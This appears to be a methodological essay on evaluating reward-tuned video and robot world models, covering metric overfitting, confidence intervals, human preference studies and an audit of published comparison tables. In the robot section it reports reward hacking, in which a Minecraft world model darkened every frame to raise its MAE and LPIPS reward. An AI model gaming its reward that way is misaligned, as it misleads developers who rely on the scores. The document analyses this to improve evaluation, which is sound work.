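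A developer can grade the references before scoring any model, then report the results with and without the worst references. If the models' ranking changes, some models were gaining points by reproducing flaws in the references.

### Choosing a checkpoint uses up a metric

A developer who saves twenty checkpoints and keeps the one with the best DISTS score has optimised for DISTS, even if DISTS was never part of the reward. This makes the score look better than it should.

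The checkpoint with the best score can look better than it is because of luck. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of $s$. The best of ten will look about $1.5s$ better than the average, and the best of twenty about $1.9s$ better. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new images removes this advantage.

Selecting a checkpoint by DISTS also favours one whose images DISTS overrates. Testing on new images doesn't remove this bias, because DISTS will overrate that checkpoint's new images too. The final evaluation therefore needs a metric that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. The same applies if the developer picked a learning rate or a loss weight by its DISTS score.

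In *FutureWorlds*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared their own robot world model with twelve others. For one of these, Wan2.2, they chose a checkpoint by its LPIPS on 32 clips, computed with AlexNet, and then judged it by its LPIPS on 128 other clips, computed with VGG. Using separate clips keeps a lucky score on the first 32 out of the final result, but the two metrics are closely related, so the final LPIPS may still make Wan2.2 look better than it is.

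They tuned their own model for 500 updates on one dataset, 200 on another and 400 on the third, but don't explain how they chose these numbers. For two of the datasets, the test clips came from a development set, the part of the data that researchers usually keep for such choices. If they used LPIPS to choose, they used the same metric to tune the model, decide when to stop tuning and evaluate the results.

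### How large a gap has to be

A difference between two average scores needs an interval around it. The models should run on the same clips, so that the calculation can use the difference $d_i$ on each clip $i$. With $n$ clips, mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Pairing the scores by clip helps because some clips are hard for every model. Suppose each model's PSNR has a standard deviation of 3 dB across clips, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of only 1.34 dB. With 128 clips, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is ±0.23 dB, compared with ±0.74 dB without pairing.

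For video, $n$ should count clips, not frames. Frames from the same clip have correlated errors, so treating 32 frames per clip as independent could make the interval up to 5.7 times too narrow.

This interval covers only the choice of clips. A claim about a reward also has to allow for the variation between training runs. With $R$ runs per method and a spread of $s_r$ between identical runs, the two sources combine into a standard error of

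$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_r^2}{R} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

With $s_r$ at 0.1 dB, one run per method and the same 128 clips, this is 0.18 dB. Doubling the number of clips lowers it to 0.16 dB, and using three runs per method instead lowers it to 0.14 dB. With one run per method, it can't fall below 0.14 dB, however many clips there are.

*FutureWorlds* reports a difference between two methods that is too small to interpret. Wu, Qian and colleagues compared two ways of generating candidate videos for reinforcement learning, an ordinary search and one that forces the candidates to differ. On one dataset, the second method had the better LPIPS, 0.1421 against 0.1424. But the second method's trained model had scored 0.1418 on a different kind of processor, a change as large as the gap between the two methods.

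### An audit of the FutureWorlds comparison

The main table in *FutureWorlds* appears to show a model that specialises in its reward metric. Each system predicts 32 frames of robot video for 128 clips from each of three datasets. RLVR-World's published reward included LPIPS. On RT-1, it beats the diffusion model Ctrl-World by only 0.36 dB in PSNR, but its LPIPS is 28% lower (lower is better).

The table below gives the RT-1 scores for seven of the thirteen systems. The second column lists the metrics in each system's reward. For RLVR-World and PersistWorld, this is the reward used in their original papers. PersistWorld is the tuned version of Ctrl-World from *Persistent Robot World Models*.

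| System | Metrics in the reward | PSNR (dB) ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | no reinforcement learning | 19.11 | 0.7110 | 0.2522 |
| RLVR-World | MAE, LPIPS | 19.47 | 0.7360 | 0.1820 |
| Vid2World | no reinforcement learning | 19.03 | 0.7210 | 0.1960 |
| DriftWorld | no reinforcement learning | 20.54 | 0.7410 | 0.2595 |
| iVideoGPT | no reinforcement learning | 15.96 | 0.5571 | 0.3833 |
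| PersistWorld | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | 18.77 | 0.6995 | 0.2717 |
| FutureWorlds | MAE, LPIPS | **22.47** | **0.8026** | **0.1551** |

An audit has to establish what each system was trained on for this comparison. Wu, Qian and colleagues give these details for some systems, such as PersistWorld, which started from the released Ctrl-World model and then had 2,000 updates on the new data and 30 of reinforcement learning. They give no such details for RLVR-World or Ctrl-World. The original RLVR-World video models were trained on RT-1 itself and predicted at most seven frames, so someone must have extended them to 32. Whether the extended version kept the original reward is unknown.

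The LPIPS gap between RLVR-World and Ctrl-World is too large to come from the choice of test clips. *FutureWorlds* reports no intervals, but by the formula, a 95% interval would include zero only if the difference in LPIPS varied by more than 0.40 from clip to clip, which is implausible when both averages are close to 0.2. For the PSNR gap, a variation of 2.1 dB would be enough. The difference between two models could easily vary that much, so the 0.36 dB lead may come from the choice of clips.

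A PSNR lead of 0.36 dB means about 8% less squared error on a typical clip, but rankings are easier to compare across metrics. Among the twelve systems other than FutureWorlds, RLVR-World ranks first on LPIPS for all three datasets but third or fourth on PSNR, which is consistent with specialisation in LPIPS.

But Vid2World has a similar profile without reinforcement learning. Its PSNR is slightly lower than Ctrl-World's, while its LPIPS is 22% better. DriftWorld has the opposite profile, with the best PSNR of the twelve models and a worse LPIPS than Ctrl-World. Models can differ in this way because of their design or main training, so the pattern doesn't prove that a reward produced it.

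The original RLVR-World results suggest how much the reward could have contributed. In Wu, Yin and colleagues' seven-frame test, tuning improved LPIPS by 9.2% and PSNR by 1.0 dB. If the gains here were similar, the untuned model would have had an LPIPS of about 0.200, 21% better than Ctrl-World, and a PSNR of about 18.5 dB, 0.6 dB worse. About three-quarters of the tuned model's LPIPS lead over Ctrl-World would then have existed before tuning. This estimate is rough, since gains over 32 frames may differ from gains over seven.

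The table has no score for RLVR-World's base model, which would make the guess unnecessary. The closest substitute is iVideoGPT, because Wu, Yin and colleagues used variants of it as their base models. But RLVR-World's LPIPS on RT-1 is less than half of iVideoGPT's, a far larger difference than tuning produced in the original experiments, so the two rows must differ in more than the tuning.

PersistWorld is another reason not to interpret a model's scores by its published reward. Its reward included all three metrics in the table, but it scores worse than Ctrl-World on all three on RT-1 and better on all three on the other two datasets. The short adaptation to new data may have affected the scores more than the reward did.

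The same caution applies to the row for FutureWorlds. Wu, Qian and colleagues begin their summary with its LPIPS on RT-1, which is 14.8% better than the next best system's. LPIPS was part of the reward there, and also part of the loss for the tokenizer that produces the model's frames. FutureWorlds also has the best PSNR, by 1.93 dB, and the best SSIM, so its advantage is not limited to LPIPS. Because PSNR is related to the pixel error in the reward, SSIM is the most independent of the three metrics.

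The paper has better evidence outside the main table, where it compares the tuned model with its base model using optical flow, which measures how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Tuning lowered the error in this motion by 12.4% on RT-1. The RT-1 reward had no separate term for motion, so this is a useful held-out result. The improvement on a second dataset, BridgeV2, was 4.6%, but this is weaker evidence because the reward there also included the change from one frame to the next.

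None of these scores establishes that the predicted robot is physically possible. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot video models, including Ctrl-World, with checks based on the robots' known dimensions. One check estimates the joints' 3D positions and measures whether the rigid parts of the arm keep their length. Videos that looked convincing could fail such checks, and standard visual metrics missed the failures.

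The table therefore shows only that, when Wu, Qian and colleagues ran the two systems, RLVR-World's frames were closer to the recordings than Ctrl-World's in LPIPS, and perhaps slightly closer in PSNR. To find out what the LPIPS reward contributed, someone would have to score RLVR-World's base model on the same clips, along with a copy of it tuned only on pixel error.

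## Checking the scores against people and against use

Even if a tuned model leads on its reward metric and several held-out metrics, viewers may not notice the improvement and a robot may not benefit from it. Developers can check by asking people to choose between outputs or by using the outputs for their intended purpose.

### Running a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, a viewer sees two models' outputs for the same input and picks one. The input has to be the same because a vote between a sunny beach and a dim kitchen would mostly reflect which scene the viewer prefers. According to *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024), paired comparisons reveal small differences well and are less affected by viewing conditions.

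What the votes mean depends on how the question is worded. Viewers can answer "Which looks more real?", a question about appearance, without seeing the original, but they need it to answer "Which is closer to the original?", which is about fidelity. The answers can differ a lot. Fan and colleagues' volunteers preferred the restrained method more often for realism than for fidelity. A single question that covers both leaves each viewer to decide how to balance them.

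Some people click on the left-hand picture when they can't decide, so the software should randomly choose which picture goes on the left for every vote. It should also hide the models' names.

Catch trials are pairs with only one reasonable answer, such as a clean photograph beside a badly blurred copy. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) used two check images in a study with 531 participants. Someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing two catch trials, but a 3% chance of passing five. The organisers should decide beforehand how many failures exclude a rater, since choosing whom to drop after seeing the votes could bias the result.

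In the same study, the researchers processed pictures before compression in a way that raised their metric scores, but participants preferred the unprocessed versions. Their votes confirmed that the metrics could be exploited. Of the metrics tested, DISTS matched the votes best and VIF worst.

With more than two generative models, the Bradley–Terry model that Ding and colleagues used can turn the votes into a ranking by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If the real figure is far from 69%, a single score per model doesn't describe people's preferences well, and the separate percentages are more informative.

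The votes can also test the metrics. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) measures how often a metric ranks two versions of a photograph in the same order as people do, and reports the result as Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. If the calculation counts each pair in both orders, kappa is twice the share of pairs on which the metric matches people, minus 1, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

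### How many votes

A study needs more votes to detect a weaker preference. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all votes would go to the better model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of votes needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

| True preference for the better model | Independent votes needed |
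|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

A study with 50 votes will usually miss a 60% preference, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the models are equal.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Votes from the same person are not, because one person may consistently care about sharpness and another about colour. If each rater casts $m$ votes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes carry about as much information as

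$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 780 votes from 20 people are worth about 270, while 780 votes from 100 people are worth about 580. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking the same people for more votes. Several votes on the same clip also overlap in what they reveal, so a study needs many clips as well as many people.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, since comparing every pair of $k$ models takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, or 10 for five models. "Uncertainty-driven Sampling" proposes showing people only the pairs whose outcome is hard to predict and using predicted preferences for the rest. This is risky for tuned models, because a predictor that shares the reward metric's weakness could make confident but wrong predictions about the pictures that exploit that weakness.

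### Choosing pairs on which the metrics disagree

When two metrics favour the same output, a vote on that pair can't show which metric is more reliable. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed creating the images on which two metrics disagree most. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) calls one metric the defender and the other the attacker, and describes the competition in these steps:

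1. Hold the defender's score fixed, for example at a PSNR of 25 dB.
2. Search for two images with that score, one that the attacker rates as high as possible and one that it rates as low as possible.
3. Ask people which of the two is better.
4. Swap the two metrics' roles and repeat.

If people clearly prefer one image, the defender's equal scores are wrong. If they can't choose, the attacker's large score gap doesn't reflect a difference they can see. In the pair described earlier, where both images have an MSE of 2,500 but their SSIMs are 0.93 and −0.54, MSE is the defender.

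Slides by Wang and Simoncelli (2005) report a small test of SSIM against MSE with five viewers. All five chose the same image in one comparison. They disagreed in another, where one viewer chose the top image twice, two chose the bottom image twice, and two chose each image once.

Even before anyone votes, the images can show what a metric responds to. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) ran the competition at five PSNR levels from 30 to 10 dB and found that its new metric penalised unstructured noise most.

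A developer with a large set of outputs can search it for pairs instead of creating new images. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) gives a rule for this. With $t$ for the metric under test and $b$ for the benchmark metric, it picks the images $i$ and $j$ that maximise

$$|t_i - t_j| - |b_i - b_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |b_i - b_j| < 1$$

Both scores are measured in just-objectionable differences, where a gap of 1 means about 75% of people would choose the better image. The rule therefore selects pairs that differ greatly on one metric and hardly at all on the other.

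To compare two tuned models, one could search the test clips for those where the metrics disagree most. Suppose that on one clip, the first model's output is better by two standard deviations on LPIPS and the second's is better by 1.5 standard deviations on PSNR. A viewer's vote on that clip is much stronger evidence about which metric to trust than a vote on a clip where both metrics favour the same output. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues extend the idea in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* to compare several metrics with few samples.

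Clips chosen for disagreement are unusual by design, so they can't show how often people would prefer one model in ordinary use. A study that also needs to measure this should include a separate random sample of clips.

### The PersistWorld human study

*Persistent Robot World Models* reports that people preferred PersistWorld, the model tuned on the combined reward, to its base model, Ctrl-World, in 174 of 217 votes (80%). The study followed several of the practices above: raters saw the true video, labelled as the reference, and two unlabelled 11-second predictions in random positions, and they could step through all three frame by frame.

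Raters judged realism and consistency with the true video in a single question. Their instructions were to look for objects that deform, disappear or jump around, the faults the tuning was meant to reduce. These faults are worth checking for in a world model, but viewers without the instructions might have had a weaker preference.

The eight raters were experts in computer vision, machine learning or robotics, and the study took place in-house. They could choose which videos to rate and skip any they felt unable to judge. If they tended to choose videos with an obvious difference, the 80% preference is higher than it would be for an average video.

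The paper reports moderate agreement between raters, with a kappa of about 0.4. If kappa was calculated from choices of "A" or "B" in random positions, two raters agreed about 70% of the time. Two raters who each favoured PersistWorld on a random 80% of clips would agree 68% of the time by chance, so the raters would have hardly agreed about which clips were the exceptions. If kappa was instead calculated from choices of "tuned" or "base", it implies 81% agreement, and the votes on any one clip were far from independent.

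The significance test gives a p-value of $3.5 \times 10^{-20}$, which the paper describes as "essentially zero chance" of a random win. The test treats the 217 votes as independent coin tosses, but each rater cast about 27 on average. If each rater's votes had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 217 votes would be equivalent to about 35 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the preference would run from roughly 67% to 93%. PersistWorld would still be clearly ahead, but the evidence would be far weaker than the p-value implies. Such calculations cannot correct for the raters' choice of videos.

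The paper also rates PersistWorld at 884.8 and the base model at 715.2 under Elo, the rating system used in chess. That gap corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, not 80%. Elo ratings change after every vote and depend on the order of the votes. One more vote for the base model would narrow the gap by about 46 points. A Bradley–Terry fit ignores the order and reproduces the 80% exactly.

PersistWorld did better on about 98% of validation clips by the paper's automatic metrics, but got 80% of the votes from human raters. Part of the gap could come from clips on which raters saw no real difference and guessed. If 60% of clips had a visible improvement and raters guessed on the rest, PersistWorld would get 80% of the votes.

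The votes support tuning on the combined reward over not tuning. They don't show whether the combined reward is better than a single metric, because raters never saw the single-metric models. The three single-metric models, the combined-reward model and the base model form ten pairs, and detecting a 60% preference in every pair would take about 1,940 independent votes in total. Preferences between the rewards may well be weaker than 60%. On the wrist camera, PersistWorld's PSNR was 1.59 dB above the base model's, while models tuned on the four rewards scored within 0.55 dB of each other in a shorter test.

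### Different scenes, different winners

An overall preference can hide the opposite preference on some kinds of picture. When Hu and colleagues compared SUPIR with HAT, people favoured SUPIR in 83.5% of comparisons overall, but they favoured HAT on hand-drawn scenes and, in 66.6% of comparisons, on cartoons and comics. Hu and colleagues suggest that SUPIR distorts stylised content. They write these results with a "greater than or equal" sign, so the percentages may include ties.

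If hand-drawn scenes made up a tenth of the test and there were no ties, SUPIR would need about 90% of the votes on the other scenes to reach 83.5% overall, and its loss on drawings would barely affect the total. Developers should therefore decide before the study which kinds of scene matter, and collect enough votes on each. Detecting a 60% preference takes 194 independent votes for each kind of scene.

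### When fidelity comes first

Hu and colleagues exempt medical imaging, remote sensing and scientific visualisation from their case for human-centred evaluation. In these fields, people treat the details of an image as facts. An enhanced scan with an invented blood vessel may look better than an accurate one, and a doctor who has never seen the true image can't tell which details the model invented.

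Fidelity should matter more than appearance whenever a false detail could change a decision. For example, if software enlarges a number plate for the police, a sharp but wrong digit is worse than a blurred one.

A processed scan can have a high PSNR and still be missing a small tumour, because the tumour covers few pixels and its loss hardly affects the average error. A better test uses scans whose findings doctors already know, and counts how many real findings survive the processing and how many false ones appear.

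### Scoring the objects and the robot

Tests of robot world models also need to focus on the details that matter. Most of a robot video is tabletop and background, so a model can score well on the whole frame even if the cup in the gripper dissolves. *Persistent Robot World Models* uses a segmentation tool to mark the robot and the objects it handles, then scores only those pixels. The table shows PersistWorld's improvement over its base model.

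| Region | PSNR gain, outside cameras | LPIPS reduction, outside | PSNR gain, wrist | LPIPS reduction, wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 1.40 dB | 14% | 1.59 dB | 11% |
| Objects only | 1.35 dB | 16% | 1.35 dB | 11% |
| Robot only | 1.63 dB | 15% | 1.74 dB | 15% |

The paper describes the gains as even more pronounced on objects than over the whole frame, which is true of LPIPS on the outside cameras, but the PSNR gains on objects are slightly smaller. Tuning still improved the objects and the robot about as much as the whole frame, which resolves the main worry. But these scores use the reward metrics, so they show where the improvement occurred, not whether it matters.

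If the mask comes only from the true frame, an extra cup that the model invents elsewhere on the table doesn't affect the score. Combining the masks from the true and predicted frames would include the extra cup in the score.

### Recovering the actions from the video

An inverse dynamics model is a network that estimates which actions produced a video. One way to test whether a world model follows the actions it receives is to run this network on the generated video and compare its estimates with those actions.

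*Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) used this test on MineWorld and NFD, two models of the game Minecraft. Each model received a starting frame and 15 player actions, such as walking forward or attacking. The table shows the F1 score for the recovered actions, which combines the share of detected actions that were correct with the share of real actions that the network detected. Image quality is the MUSIQ score divided by 100.

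| Reward | MineWorld F1 | MineWorld PSNR (dB) | NFD F1 | NFD PSNR (dB) | NFD image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 | 15.32 | 0.77 | 16.95 | **0.692** |
| MAE and LPIPS | 0.71 | 15.47 | 0.77 | 17.09 | 0.645 |
| Human-preference network | 0.73 | 15.50 | 0.76 | 17.45 | 0.689 |
| Recovered actions | **0.81** | **15.78** | **0.83** | **17.48** | 0.688 |

Tuning on RLVR-World's reward, which uses MAE and LPIPS, slightly improved PSNR but barely changed how well the models followed actions. It also made the videos darker. Ye and colleagues explain that part of the training data was dark, so a model could raise its reward by darkening every frame. They call this reward hacking, and the fall in NFD's image quality is consistent with it.

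They also point out that both metrics average over the whole frame, although an action's effect may show in only a small part of it. When the player turns a corner, the reward also penalises any new scenery that differs from the recording, even if it is plausible.

The F1 scores in the last row are weaker evidence, because the inverse dynamics model used to compute them also supplied the reward for those versions. Even real game videos score only 0.87 because the network makes mistakes, and a world model could learn to produce movements that are easy for this particular network to recognise. A second network with different training would give a fairer test. PSNR is better evidence because it was not part of the reward, and it improved for both models. Human raters also preferred the versions tuned on recovered actions, but they judged only ten videos for each type of model.

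Le Thien and colleagues compared their physical checks, which a video can fail even when it shows the right actions, with two annotators' grades. Their single-camera check flags abrupt movements and changes in the arm's dimensions. It scored 73.5% at detecting faulty videos, compared with 58.4% for the best vision-language model, though they used human labels to set its threshold, which may have helped its score. Their other check, for consistency between cameras, had a rank correlation of 0.749 with the annotators' grades, compared with 0.326 for the best vision-language model. Neither check covers contact, so a video can pass even if the gripper lifts a cup without touching it properly.

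### Testing robot policies inside the model

Developers often want a world model so they can test a robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, without running the robot. The policy picks an action, the model predicts what the camera would record next, and the policy reacts to that prediction. The simulation is useful if policies succeed in it about as often as they do in reality.

Wu and colleagues tested this for RLVR-World with four policies that open and close drawers. They ran 30 simulations of each policy on each of six tasks. A single annotator judged success from the final frame, without knowing which model or policy had produced it. They compared the results with those from SIMPLER, a conventional simulator that engineers build by hand for each task. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the average gap from the real rate, calculated from those success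 rates.

| Task | Test | RT-1, start of training | RT-1-X | RT-1, 15% trained | RT-1, fully trained | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Real robot | 0.0 | 51.9 | 70.4 | 81.5 | – |
| Open drawer | SIMPLER, better version | 0.0 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 60.1 | 17.0 |
| Open drawer | Base model | 4.4 | 18.8 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 22.6 |
| Open drawer | Tuned model | 3.3 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 62.2 | **12.4** |
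| Close drawer | Real robot | 0.0 | 74.1 | 88.9 | 92.6 | – |
| Close drawer | SIMPLER, better version | 27.8 | 89.1 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 17.9 |
| Close drawer | Base model | 20.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 15.3 |
| Close drawer | Tuned model | 18.9 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 88.9 | **8.9** |

Tuning moved all eight success rates closer to the real ones. This is good evidence that the MAE and LPIPS reward improved something useful here, since the reward did not use success rates. Wu and colleagues also write that video world models match reality better than SIMPLER does. This is true of the tuned model, but the base model did worse than the better version of SIMPLER on opening drawers.

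Tuning barely reduced false successes. The untrained policy never closed a drawer in reality, but it appeared to succeed in 18.9% of the tuned model's simulations, compared with 20.0% of the base model's. Wu and colleagues left out tasks that involve picking up objects because false successes were so common. The simulated robot sometimes grasped an object from a distance. The researchers attribute this to the training recordings, which were made by experts and contain no failed grasps.

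PSNR and LPIPS can easily miss this fault, because the test clips come from the same kind of recordings. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, a model that shows every grasp succeeding will score well. A direct test would use actions that should fail, such as closing the gripper beside the cup, and count how often the model shows the cup rising anyway.

*Persistent Robot World Models* reports a similar experiment with three policies and three tasks. It measures how far each policy gets through a task, such as reaching for, grasping and lifting a banana. The correlation between simulated and real progress was 0.822 for PersistWorld and 0.796 for its base model. If the correlation uses nine points, one for each policy and task, the 95% interval around 0.822 runs from about 0.35 to 0.96, so the difference is almost no evidence that PersistWorld tracks real progress better. Correlation also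 ignores a constant bias, and the paper notes that both models made the tasks too easy.

The paper's other measure looks more impressive, but it rests on few real attempts. For each policy, the measure considers the other policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real gap in performance. It then averages these gaps across policies. Tuning reduced the average from 0.053 to 0.006. Each real score is an average of only five attempts at a task with three or five steps, so one more completed step in one attempt changes a score by 0.04 to 0.07. That could reverse the order of two policies with close scores.

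A more demanding test is to train a policy on the generated videos and run it on a real robot. The same researchers used each world model to generate 50 simulated attempts at picking up one of four blocks, then fine-tuned a policy called π0 on each set. On the real robot, average progress through the task was 0.350 before this training, 0.558 after training on the base model's simulations and 0.667 after training on PersistWorld's. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. If the standard deviation between attempts were 0.35, the difference of 0.109 between the two world models would have a standard error of 0.11. The result favours PersistWorld, but ruling out luck would take several times as many attempts.
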